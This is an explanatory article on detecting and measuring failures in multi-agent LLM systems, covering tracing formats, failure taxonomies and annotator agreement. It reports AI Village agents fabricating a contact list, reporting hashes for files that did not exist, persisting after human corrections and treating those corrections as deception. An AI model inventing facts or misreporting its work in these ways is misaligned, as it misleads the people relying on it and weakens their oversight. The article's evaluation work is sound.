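# What current tools can and cannot measure about failures in multi-agent LLM systems

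## What counts as a failure of a group of agents

A multi-agent LLM system is software in which two or more agents, each running on a large language model (LLM), affect one another's work. Developers build such systems to write code, research questions on the web, process documents and answer customers. As with human teams, the appeal is that agents can split a job and check each other's work. But they can also fail in ways that none of them would fail alone. Someone has to test each system for these failures, ideally before people depend on it, and the methods for doing so are still new.

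For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. They had yet to see an organisation deliberately connect agents across several business functions. The main exception was coding tools, where one agent often starts several workers and gives each a sub-task. Elsewhere, agents can interact by accident when two of them edit the same document or calendar.

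### Agents, runs, traces and handoffs

An *agent* is a language model inside a software loop. The model produces a plan, the surrounding software carries out the next action with a tool such as a web search or an order form, the result goes back to the model, and the loop repeats. A chatbot that answers once has no such loop, nor does a fixed pipeline that sends every document through the same three prompts. "Plan" here means only that the model's output looks like what a person would write when planning, and Reid and colleagues warn against reading more into the word.

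In a *multi-agent system*, at least two agents can change what the other does or what information it has. They can do this through a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that both can edit, and the agents can be copies of a single design. Shared files count because they can mislead agents, as one did in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked a second agent to look the list up, and the second agent created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for four days, while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find.

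A *run* is one execution of the system on one task. Its *trace* is the stored record of messages, tool calls, results and whatever reasoning the software saved. A *handoff* is the point where one agent passes work or information to another. An agent that sorts insurance claims might write the next agent a paragraph or fill in a form with fields for the policy number, date and amount. Reid and colleagues strongly favour the form because software can check it for empty fields, which are easier to spot than a missing sentence.

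### A shop with three agents

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example that shows why the group needs separate attention. Gradient Institute prepared the report for the Australian government's industry department, and it covers systems whose agents all belong to one organisation.

A retailer runs one agent to forecast sales, one to order stock and one to set prices. The forecasting agent detects a TikTok trend for retro games consoles, predicts a 300% surge in demand and sends the forecast to the other two at the same time. The ordering agent buys heavily, assuming prices will stay the same. The pricing agent raises prices by 250%. Demand collapses just as the shipments arrive, leaving the retailer with a warehouse full of consoles it can't sell at the new price.

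The example has no figures for stock or costs, so take some made-up ones. The shop holds 100 consoles, which cost it $90 each, and normally sells 100 a month at $100. The trend lifts demand to 400 at that price. At $350, which is the 250% rise, suppose 100 people would still buy. The month's profit then depends on what the two agents do together, with unsold stock counted as a cost:

| | Price stays at $100 | Price rises to $350 |
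|---|---|---|
| No extra order (100 consoles) | 100 sold, $1,000 profit | 100 sold, $26,000 profit |
| 300 more ordered (400 consoles) | 400 sold, $4,000 profit | 100 sold, $1,000 loss |

Each agent can be tested separately. The forecasting agent passes because demand at the current price does rise to 400. The ordering agent's test gives it the forecast and holds the price at $100, and the extra order raises profit from $1,000 to $4,000. The pricing agent's test holds the stock at 100 consoles, and the higher price raises profit from $1,000 to $26,000. All three agents pass even though the shop loses money, because each test holds fixed what another agent is about to change.

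The pricing agent had no information about the large delivery on the way, so charging $350 does not by itself make it a bad pricing agent. Perhaps it should have asked the ordering agent, but a test without an ordering agent cannot show whether it would.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that safety is not compositional, meaning that a system can be unsafe even if each of its agents is safe alone. It counts a system as unsafe if any agent, at any step, requests a program from a set of dangerous ones. The proof constructs numbered agents that are safe on every input in isolation, but a pair of them is unsafe exactly when their numbers match. This shows that such pairs can exist, but not how often real agents behave like one. It does justify the advice in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) that deployers test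 for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even if each agent has already passed a safety evaluation.

### Wrong results, errors and coordination failures

In everyday use, "failure" can mean a wrong final result, a mistake along the way, or a breakdown between agents. These occur separately more often than one might expect.

A wrong result is the simplest failure to define, provided someone has specified the right one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a task as $S = (G, I, \mathcal{A}, B)$, where $G$ is a condition the final state must meet, $I$ is a set of conditions that must hold along the way, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions the agents may take, and $B$ is a budget. A run completes the task if $G$ holds at the end, and completes it within the rules if the agents also took only actions in $\mathcal{A}$ and kept to $I$. For the shop, $G$ might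 be "sell the consoles at a profit", and $\mathcal{A}$ might exclude large orders without a manager's approval. In the example, each agent has its own goal, but nobody specified a $G$ for the shop as a whole.

An error is a deviation in the state of the run, and it may not affect the result. Wang and colleagues count an error as recovered if, for example, an agent sends a badly formed request to a tool, gets an error message and then sends a correct request. They count unauthorised disclosure of data as a safety failure, however good the final answer is. They also found one run in their sample that ended with the correct answer after a faulty process.

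Errors are very common in runs that end well. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. They took 500 debates that had reached the right answer and had them labelled for errors without information about the outcome. At least one error appeared in 91.2% of them, so counting every error as a failure would mean classifying most of these successful debates as failures.

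Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of the debates that ended correctly and 35% of those that ended wrongly. Errors in the use of tools and evidence appeared in 39% of the successes and 38% of the failures. Coordination errors appeared in 14% of the successes and 53% of the failures, though I would not rely too heavily on the size of that difference.

The labelling process for the failed debates seems to have started with a summary of how each debate failed, which could inflate the count. But the matching figures for reasoning errors suggest that the labeller was not just finding more of every kind of problem in the failed runs.

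A *coordination failure* arises from how agents interact, even if each agent's own step looks reasonable. Pitre and colleagues use "coordination" for a narrower category, separate from communication and consensus. The shop has a coordination failure. It would still have one if a rival had run out of consoles that week and buyers had paid $350 for all 400, because the ordering and pricing agents would have worked just as blindly despite the good result.

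A run can also produce a wrong result without any coordination failure. Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed runs, includes 58 from Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs four others. Wang and colleagues searched the raw text and found that 26 of the 58 had crashed when the model provider's content filter stopped the directing agent. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-agent security, warns against taking any failure in a multi-agent setting as evidence that interaction caused it. Showing that interaction was the cause requires a comparison. For the shop, Reid and colleagues suggest running each agent alone to see whether it reasons adequately.

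### Six ways for a group to fail

A *failure mode* is a named type of failure. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues describes six for groups of agents:

- In a cascading reliability failure, one agent makes a mistake, such as reading 10.5K on a bar chart as 105K, and the agents after it accept the figure and build on it.
- In a communication failure, meaning goes missing between sender and receiver, as when one agent reports that a damaged substation is "stable" and another announces to the public that the power is back.
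- Monoculture collapse is a shared blind spot: five fraud detectors built on the same model can all miss the same fraud, and their agreement then looks like confirmation.
- Conformity bias leads agents to repeat and reinforce another agent's claim when they should check it, and each new agreement adds to the pressure on the rest.
- An agent with a deficient theory of mind acts on wrong assumptions about what the other agents know, aim for or will do next.
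- Mixed motive dynamics set agents with different targets against each other, so that one splits its purchases into $9,999 pieces to stay under an approval limit that another has just introduced.

The report classifies the shop's failure as deficient theory of mind, which is reasonable, but other categories fit too. If the forecast left out the price it was based on, the shop also had a communication failure. The separate targets for ordering and pricing also look a lot like mixed motives.

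Reid and colleagues revised the list in their 2026 follow-up. They now class monoculture, conformity bias and mixed motives as risk factors, meaning conditions that make a failure more likely but are not failures themselves. The failure is now false consensus, their term for agreement on a wrong answer, and monoculture and conformity bias are two ways it can arise. This classification is better because a company can run a monoculture, such as five copies of one model, for years without anything going wrong.

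### Four questions

Someone assessing a system wants to know whether it failed, how, why, and how often. People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the next.

We can tell from the shop's accounts whether it failed, but not how. The warehouse would be just as full if the surge had never existed and the forecasting agent had misread a chart. That would be a cascading failure, which needs a quite different remedy.

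If the assessor reads the trace and settles on deficient theory of mind, that label describes what went wrong between two agents but not why. The ordering and pricing agents may have had no channel between them, or they may have had one that their instructions never mentioned. There may also be no single step to blame. In the table above, cancelling either the order or the price rise would have prevented the month's failure, and the two happened at the same time.

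Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions. They also describe two other obstacles to finding a cause. The record may be incomplete, or it may be complete but the decisive step is hard to identify. They write that better record-keeping deals with both of these, while diffuse causation can only be attributed to the participating agents together. The claim about record-keeping is convincing for incomplete records but less so for complete ones, because there the assessor lacks a way to interpret the record.

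Even a full explanation of one bad month is little help in predicting the next hundred. Language models produce their output partly by random sampling, so the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, and measuring how often a failure occurs requires repeated runs. Risk managers distinguish a failure mode, which is something that could happen, from a risk, which also includes how probable it is and how severe the consequences would be. Listing more failure modes doesn't supply that information. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that practitioners cannot infer from a system's design which of the fourteen failure modes in the MAST taxonomy it is most likely to show.

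### Five kinds of validity

Each of the four answers rests on a measurement. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from it, so a test can be valid for one conclusion and useless for another. The pricing agent's test is good evidence that the agent can price a fixed stock of consoles, but it is almost no evidence that the shop will make money. Reid and colleagues distinguish five kinds of validity.

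Content validity concerns whether a test covers the relevant cases. A simulation of the shop might include hundreds of surges, late deliveries and price wars but never let the ordering and pricing agents act on the same forecast at once, which is the case that matters here.

Construct validity is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. The report's example of a superficial proxy is a coordination score that counts messages expressing agreement. The ordering and pricing agents exchange no messages, so there is nothing to count. If they did exchange messages, two polite agents with incompatible plans could score very well. More runs would make the count more precise, but it still wouldn't measure coordination.

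To establish criterion validity, the assessor compares the test with something outside it, usually a real outcome. In one proposed test for the shop, each agent writes down what it expects the others to do before it acts. The ordering agent might predict a price cut shortly before the pricing agent raises prices. The test has criterion validity if shops whose agents predict each other well in testing later lose less money through such clashes.

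External validity is the extent to which a finding holds in other settings. An agent that plays greedily in a prisoner's dilemma, a simplified game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate, may or may not be greedy when it negotiates with another department over a real budget. The same uncertainty applies whenever findings from a simulation are used to predict how agents will behave in real use.

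Writers on measurement don't all divide the subject this way. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats content and criterion validity as evidence for construct validity, and *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) includes external validity as well. The 2026 follow-up by Reid and colleagues defines validity more narrowly, as the degree to which a test result predicts behaviour in deployment. That is probably what most companies care about, but a bad measure can meet this definition. For example, agents in a debate tend to agree and be right on easy questions, so a count of agreements would predict success well until the questions got harder.

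Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on a test result. Suppose the retailer's system passes its coordination test, so the retailer stops asking a manager to approve large orders. If the test didn't cover a surge in which both agents act at once, the agents could order 300 extra consoles, and the one person likely to notice would no longer be checking.

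## Recording what the agents did

The answers to all four questions depend on the trace. If it doesn't include the information the ordering agent had when it bought the consoles, an assessor can't tell whether the forecast was bad or the agent misused a good one. Developers decide what to record before the run, often thinking more about cost and speed than about failures.

### How a trace is put together

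Most traces consist of *spans*. A span records one operation, such as a model call, a tool call or an agent's whole turn, with its start and end times. An *event* records something that happens at a single moment, such as an error. Each span has its own identifier, an identifier for the whole trace, and the identifier of its parent, which is the operation that started it. Software can use the parent identifiers to rebuild the run as a tree.

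A trace of the shop's bad decision might look like this, with made-up times:

| Span | Parent | Operation | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Whole restocking run | 09:00:00 | 09:00:41 |
| 2 | 1 | Forecasting agent | 09:00:00 | 09:00:12 |
| 3 | 1 | Ordering agent | 09:00:13 | 09:00:30 |
| 4 | 3 | Tool: place order | 09:00:27 | 09:00:29 |
| 5 | 1 | Pricing agent | 09:00:13 | 09:00:40 |
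| 6 | 5 | Tool: set price | 09:00:35 | 09:00:36 |

The ordering and pricing agents started together, so neither could have had the other's decision in its starting instructions. But the order completed six seconds before the pricing agent changed the price, so the pricing agent could have looked it up if it had a tool for doing so. The trace contains no such call.

The parent links record which operation started each one, but not what influenced it. The forecast influenced both later decisions, but the tree shows it only as a sibling of the two agents that used it. An assessor needs the text of the messages to see that influence.

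Agents often run in separate programs or on separate machines. To join their records, the sender's software has to pass along the trace identifier and its own span identifier, and the receiver's software has to store them. If either step fails, the records end up in two unconnected traces. Timestamps are a poor substitute because clocks on different machines can disagree. A ten-second error could make a price rise that followed an order appear to come before it.

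Work passed through shared files is even harder to trace. A file carries no trace identifier unless someone adds one, so if one agent writes a file on Monday and another opens it on Friday, nothing in Friday's trace links to Monday's.

### A common format that is still changing

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for these records, so that monitoring tools from different companies can read them. Its conventions for generative AI call an agent's turn `invoke_agent`, a call to a model `chat`, and the use of a tool `execute_tool`. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also has fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, and for the conversation a message belongs to. Greptime (2026), which sells a database for monitoring data, lists later additions, including a span for a whole workflow, like span 1 above, and conventions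 for MCP, a widely used protocol for connecting agents to tools.

The conventions are not yet stable. They have moved to a separate repository, according to a notice on the project's website (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026) dates the move to June 2026 and reports that, as of 21 August, the new repository still had the status "Development" and no official release.

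Field names change between versions. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and OpenTelemetry specified that existing recording software should keep its old version unless users opt in to the new one. Two agents in one system can therefore store the same fact under different names, and a search for one name will miss the other agent's records. It helps to save the version number with every trace.

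A bigger problem for an assessor is that the default settings leave out the content agents receive and produce. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, as published in April 2026, advises recording software not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless users opt in, because they are often large and sensitive. Recording the inputs and results of tool calls is also optional. With those defaults, the shop's trace would include almost everything in the table above except the forecast, the number of consoles and the $350 price. An assessor could use that trace to find a slow tool, but it would hardly help explain a coordination failure.

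### How much the missing inputs matter

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured the cost of leaving inputs out. They describe each step of a run as

$$o_t = (x_t, y_t, a(t), \textit{step\_id}_t, \textit{agent\_id}_t)$$

where $a(t)$ is the agent that acts at step $t$, $x_t$ is the input it receives and $y_t$ is its output. The input is $x_t = \phi(h_{t-1})$, where $h_{t-1}$ is the history of the run so far and $\phi$ stands for whatever the surrounding software does to turn that history into a prompt. It may cut long messages, summarise old ones or add instructions. Even a complete list of outputs therefore doesn't tell an assessor what an agent had to go on.

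Who&When, the collection of 184 failed runs, stores outputs but not the matching inputs. Chen and colleagues concluded that in at least 21% of its cases, a developer could not reliably identify the agent and step responsible for the failure from the outputs.

For their own collection, TraceElephant, they placed software between the agents and the model that copied every request and response. They gathered 220 failed runs from three systems, and experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. One of the systems, SWE-Agent, is a single agent with several working parts, so a fifth of the runs say little about groups. The researchers then had an LLM-based tool search each trace and name the agent and the step, first with the whole trace and then with parts removed:

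| What the trace contained | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task, agents or system design | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The abstract reports an improvement of "up to 76%", which refers to the rise from 17% to 30%, or 13 percentage points. That is still a large gain for a change in record-keeping. The runs from the two multi-agent systems average 25.1 steps, according to *ReCast* (2026), a later paper that reuses them, so 30% is also far better than guessing.

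Better records remove one obstacle to finding a cause, but a larger one remains. Even with everything recorded, the tool found the right step in only three runs out of ten. It had also been given the correct answer to the task, which an assessor of a live system often lacks. Without that answer, it found the step in 26% of runs.

The formula also assumes that exactly one agent acts at a time, but the shop's ordering and pricing agents work simultaneously. A record of such a system needs start and end times as well as a step number. Otherwise, it will show simultaneous decisions as if they happened one after another.

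### Runs that fail without an error

It would be convenient to store full traces only for runs that fail. That requires software that notices the failure, and often none does.

In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test suite of twelve multi-agent systems, including a financial analyst, a travel planner and a marketing team. They ran each system at least 20 times, with a limit of ten minutes per run. Recording software based on OpenTelemetry captured the sequence of calls, cost, delays, and processor and memory use. To study accuracy, they gave the same questions to only three general-purpose designs from the suite, and varied the underlying model and access to web search.

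Of the failures Ma and colleagues found, 47.6% were missing or underspecified answers and 27.7% were wrong facts. They call these two groups, which make up about 75% of failures, silent because the run finishes normally with a plausible-looking answer. Another 16.0% were empty answers, 6.4% were exceptions (errors raised by the software), 1.9% were timeouts and 0.5% were something else.

The paper counts empty answers as explicit failures. A check can easily catch them, but without one, an empty answer may not trigger an error. Exceptions and timeouts do trigger errors, but they account for only 8% of the failures, so an alarm that responds only to software errors could miss about nine failures in ten.

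These percentages are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often the systems failed. They also come from three designs, mostly with small models from 2024 and 2025, and an LLM judge labelled the failures. Other systems will have different percentages, but they can also fail silently, because the software that runs the agents has no correct answer to check their output against. OpenTelemetry's field for the type of error, one of the few fields the project has declared stable, stays empty in a silent failure.

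In the Plan-and-Execute design, one agent carries out the steps and another revises the plan. Ma and colleagues found runs in which the first agent returned the correct answer and the second kept rejecting it until time ran out. Someone who read only the messages would see the correct answer and might count the run as a success. The timeout appears only in the software's log, so an assessor needs that log as well as the messages.

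### What a full record can still lack

Suppose the developers switch everything on. Some of the remaining gaps are a matter of collecting more.

A drive's version history usually lists the account that created a shared file, but agents that share a login all appear under the same name. The history also doesn't record what information the agent used when it wrote the file. To trace that information, the software has to save the run's identifier with each version.

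When agents from two organisations interact, neither organisation can fully record what the other's agent did. If the shop's ordering agent haggles with a supplier's agent, the shop can record every message it sends and receives, but not the supplier's instructions or the inputs to the supplier's agent. A contract could require both sides to keep their records under a common identifier and produce them after an incident, though a supplier has an obvious reason to resist while prices are being negotiated.

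A trace also can't record a message that no agent sent. The ordering agent never told the pricing agent about the delivery, so there was no operation for a span to record. Software can detect this omission only if someone has written a rule, such as "report every order above $5,000 to the pricing agent". It can then search for large orders with no report after them. Without a rule, the assessor has to decide what the agent should have sent, and more logging won't answer that question.

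The record also omits how the receiver interpreted a message. In the substation example, it would contain the word "stable" and the announcement that the power was back, but the assessor would have to infer the misreading that happened between them. Developers could expose some misunderstandings by making each receiver restate a message before acting on it. But the restatement is also model output, and the agent may not act in line with it.

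### Why stored reasoning may not explain an action

Many models produce written reasoning before they act. This reasoning may not explain what they do next, and it is often missing from the record. Some providers return only a summary of it, or nothing, so the assessor may have only a count of the tokens (word fragments) the model used.

Even a complete copy may not show why an agent acted as it did. The model's next action depends on everything in its input, not only the written reasoning, and that reasoning may omit some influences. Suppose the pricing agent's reasoning reads "demand has tripled, so the price should rise", but its input also contained an old price list with consoles at $350. The assessor can delete the list and rerun the step several times. If the agent now usually charges $150, the list had a large effect on the price even though the reasoning didn't mention it.

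Agents' accounts of what they did can be wrong as well. In the AI Village, Claude agents tried over two weeks to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, and most contained factual errors or inventions. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* does not call these lies because nobody knows what the agents' "true" intent was. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, describes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* how such claims come to seem more certain over time. The agents carry information between sessions in memory files, which they shorten when the files get too long. A note such as "I verified before reporting" can remain even if the check was incomplete, while the doubts that went with it are lost.

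An agent's reasoning is still worth storing, because a written plan to make something up would be strong evidence that the agent did so, although the absence of such a plan would be only weak evidence that it didn't.

### The list of 93 people

The invented contact list from the AI Village involves nearly all of these gaps. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, from the group that runs the Village, identifies the agent that created the empty file as Claude Sonnet 3.7. It treated o3's request to look up the list as an instruction to create a file, which it called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". Different logs would have exposed the mistake at different stages:

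| Stage | Log to check | What the assessor would look for |
|---|---|---|
| o3 announces the list | o3's full inputs and tool results up to then | No source for the 93 contacts |
| Sonnet creates a file in response to o3 | The message Sonnet received and its next tool call | A request to find something, followed by a call that creates it |
| Other agents find the file | The file's version history | Sonnet as creator, no earlier version, no contents |
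| The list enters the agents' memories | Every version of each memory file, with the agent's input at each edit | A note that the list exists, with no contacts in the input |
| Humans say there is no list, and the search goes on | The chat log and each agent's later inputs | Whether the correction reached the agent and stayed in its memory |
| Claude Opus 4 "rebuilds" the list | The tool log of its mailbox search | Addresses of the other agents and the helpdesk |

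The failure would probably have been easiest to stop at the point shown in the second row. A tool that returned "no such file" and required separate permission to create one would have shown within minutes that o3 was wrong.

By the last stage, Opus had filled a mailing list with the addresses of its fellow agents, and Sonnet had made a similar list that included three venues. Checking only the final files would have been misleading, because the lists did contain contacts.

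Tool logs can also expose false reports about files. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for files that weren't there. A SHA-256 hash is a long code that a program computes from a file's contents, so if the tool log shows neither a file nor a computation, the agent made the hash up.

The published accounts can't replace the raw logs. According to the recap, the search lasted four days. In the other page, a day-by-day timeline, the agents search for the list on day 63 and an organiser corrects them on day 73. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote most of that timeline, which carries a warning that it may be inaccurate. The organiser's message is about lost responses to a sign-up form, so it may concern a related false memory rather than the contact list.

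Kozobarich describes a similar incident, possibly the same one. Agents spent a day looking for a document that didn't exist and took the humans' correction as an attempt to deceive them. Their logs recorded the search, and the agents treated the fact that they had searched as evidence that the document had existed.

The logs in the table would not show why o3 announced a list. According to the recap, it did so "for no apparent reason", and given the limits of stored reasoning, even an assessor with every record might be unable to find out why.

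### Choosing what to keep

There is a strong case for recording everything in pre-release testing, including full inputs and outputs, tool calls with their results, memory files, and the version of every prompt, model and tool. Test data can be artificial, so privacy is less of an obstacle. OpenTelemetry considers it suitable to put the content directly into the spans in such settings if the volume is manageable.

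In real use, the recorded text may contain customers' names, medical details or trade secrets. For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting only a reference to it in the trace. An engineer can then see that the pricing agent received a message at 09:00:13 without having permission to read it. Replacing each customer's name with a unique code, used consistently throughout, also protects privacy. It lets an assessor follow one customer through several handoffs, which is harder if the software blanks out names.

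Many companies save money by keeping only a sample of traces. Keeping only those with errors is a mistake because it would discard all the silent failures in *MAESTRO*. Keeping a random sample as well leaves an assessor at least some of these failures to find.

Detailed logging may also slow the agents down, as Ma and colleagues warn about their own. In a system like the shop, where the result can depend on which agent finishes first, the assessor should check that failures are about as common with logging switched off.

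The team should avoid overwriting the records it keeps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends keeping an original record that software can add to but never change, and storing summaries and searchable copies separately. If a summary omits something important, the team can make a new one from the original. When agents rewrite their own memory files, as in the Village, the team can't do this unless something else saves the old versions.

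The last choice is whether to make runs repeatable. Playing back stored responses only shows the same run again. To test a suspected cause, the assessor has to restart the run from a chosen step, change something, and let the models generate new responses. That requires saved copies of the files and web pages as they were at that step, and stand-ins for any tool that has real effects, so that the test doesn't place real orders, for example.

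A restarted run may also take a different course for no interesting reason. Many model providers accept a seed, a number that makes the random choices more repeatable, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to give the same result. Ma and colleagues compared repeated runs in two ways. If $A$ is the set of agent-to-agent links in one run and $B$ the set in another, the first score is the share of links that the runs had in common:

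$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The second score is the length of the longest series of calls that occurred in the same order in both runs, divided by the length of the longer run. If the forecasting agent contacts ordering and then pricing in one run, and pricing and then ordering in the next, the first score is 1 and the second is 0.5. Across the twelve systems, the first score averaged 0.86 and the second 0.65. The same agents tended to contact one another each time, but the order varied a good deal. One successful restarted run is therefore weak evidence that the change fixed anything, and the assessor should repeat both the changed and the unchanged version.

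The measured benefit of restarting runs is modest so far. When Chen and colleagues let their tool restart runs from the steps it flagged as suspect, its accuracy in identifying the decisive step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or from about 67 to 73 correct out of 220.

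## Sorting failures into types

Once a trace is complete enough to read, an assessor can start to work out how the run failed, usually with a *taxonomy*, a list of defined failure modes. The assessor reads each trace, marks the modes that appear in it and counts the marks. Counting is easier than knowing whether another reader would have made the same marks, or whether a common mode contributed to the failures.

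### Fourteen modes from 150 traces

Reid and colleagues' six modes are ways a group of agents could fail. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) from failures they found in traces.

Six experts studied 150 traces from five systems that wrote software or solved maths problems. They used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers start without categories, note what they see, and repeatedly compare and group their notes. They stopped when further traces produced no new kinds of failure. Each expert spent over 20 hours on this, and the average trace had more than 15,000 lines. Even if no two experts read the same trace, they had only roughly 50 minutes for each one, so they must have skimmed much of the text.

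Three annotators then tested the draft. In each of three rounds, they independently labelled five traces, discussed every disagreement, and rewrote, merged or dropped definitions. The result was fourteen modes in three categories:

| Category | Mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Breaking the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Stepping outside an assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
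| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
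| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |

The largest failure mode under "inter-agent misalignment", at about two fifths of the category, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action. A single agent working alone can also show this mismatch, so the category's total overstates how many of the failures came from interaction between agents.

Stopping when new traces reveal no new failure modes can also miss rare ones. A failure mode that occurs in one run in 100 has a 22% chance of not appearing in 150 traces, and one that occurs in one run in 500 has a 74% chance.

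The modes also overlap. In the shop with three agents, the ordering agent withheld information about the delivery, the pricing agent didn't ask for any, and nobody checked the order against the price. A reader could reasonably mark one, two or all three of these modes. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty when information goes missing. The sender may have withheld it, the receiver may have ignored it, or the software may have cut it from the conversation history. Distinguishing these cases often requires the agents' inputs, which many traces don't include.

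### How far two readers agree

In one round, each pair of annotators made 70 yes-or-no decisions: fourteen modes for each of five traces. Simple percentage agreement is misleading here because most of the answers are no. Two people who each ticked 15% of the boxes at random, without reading anything, would still agree on about three quarters of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

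Here $p_o$ is the share of decisions on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Cemri and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.88 for their final rounds. These made-up results for one pair, with about 15% of the answers positive, give the same figure:

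| | Second rater: yes | Second rater: no |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: yes | 9 | 1 |
| First rater: no | 1 | 59 |

The raters agree on 68 of 70 decisions, so $p_o = 0.971$. Each says yes 10 times, so by chance they would agree on

$$p_e = \left(\tfrac{10}{70}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{60}{70}\right)^2 = 0.755$$

of them. Kappa is then $(0.971 - 0.755)/(1 - 0.755) = 0.88$.

Only two disagreements separate this pair from a perfect score. If they had disagreed twice more, with the same number of yeses each, kappa would have been 0.77. A common approximation for the standard error is

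$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{n(1-p_e)^2}}$$

With $n = 70$ this gives 0.08, and a 95% interval from roughly 0.72 to 1.

Even that interval is too narrow, because the formula treats the 70 decisions as independent. Two raters who understand a confusing trace differently will probably disagree about several modes at once, so 70 decisions about five traces provide less information than 70 independent ones. Averaging over the three pairs of raters helps only a little, because the pairs share members and rate the same traces.

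The annotators had also spent about ten hours settling their disagreements. Their kappa therefore shows that people who have discussed the definitions can apply them in the same way. A newcomer with only the written definitions might do worse. A further round of labelling, on traces from two systems not used to build the list, gave a kappa of 0.79. The paper's introduction attributes that figure to the automatic labeller, but its methods section describes human labelling.

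A single kappa for the whole list provides almost no information about agreement on the rare modes. In the published data, withholding information accounts for 0.85% of labels. At that rate, with ten labels per round, it would appear about once in twelve rounds. The annotators held three rounds, so they may have agreed very well without ever labeling a case of it.

### What the percentages count

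The percentages in the table of modes are shares of all the labels. They add up to 100, apart from a rounding error of 0.05, whereas percentages of runs would have no reason to, because one run can show several modes. Cemri and colleagues describe the figures as the prevalence of each mode in 1,642 traces, so a reader could easily mistake the 15.7% for repeated steps for the share of runs that contained them.

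Multiplying a share by the average number of labels per run gives a rate per run. With two labels per run, repeated steps would affect 31% of runs, and with four, 63%. Shares also depend on one another. If a developer eliminated repeated steps, the share of every other failure mode would rise by nearly a fifth, even though none of those failures had become more common.

An LLM judge assigned the labels. Its agreement with human experts had reached a kappa of 0.77. The traces are also unevenly spread across systems. ChatDev and MetaGPT, in which agents play the staff of a software company, together produced 760 of them, and another 597 came from maths problems run on a framework called AG2.

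The traces come from GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, all now superseded. The mix of failures changes with both the model and the system's design. Cemri and colleagues found 39% fewer system-design failures when MetaGPT ran on GPT-4o than when it ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. MetaGPT also had at least 60% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two categories, but 1.56 times as many in verification. An assessor can still use MAST's definitions with a current system, but can't use the percentages to estimate how that system will fail.

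How often a label appears is also a poor guide to what to fix first. Stepping outside an assigned role accounts for only 1.5% of labels. In ChatDev, the chief product officer agent sometimes did this by ending a conversation without the chief executive agent's agreement. The researchers changed the workflow to give the chief executive the final say, which contributed to a 9.4% increase in the success rate. In a separate test, they added a check of the finished program against the task's overall goal, and the success rate rose by 15.6%. The test set had only 30 tasks, so this was about five more working programs.

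### Failures in debates

MAST's traces come mostly from agents that divide up a job. In October 2026, Pitre and colleagues published a study of agents that debate an answer. They ran 7,300 tasks in medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other fields, mostly with three, five or seven agents built on open models. Of these, 3,543 ended with the wrong answer, and the researchers built their taxonomy from the 3,211 failed debates that lasted more than one round.

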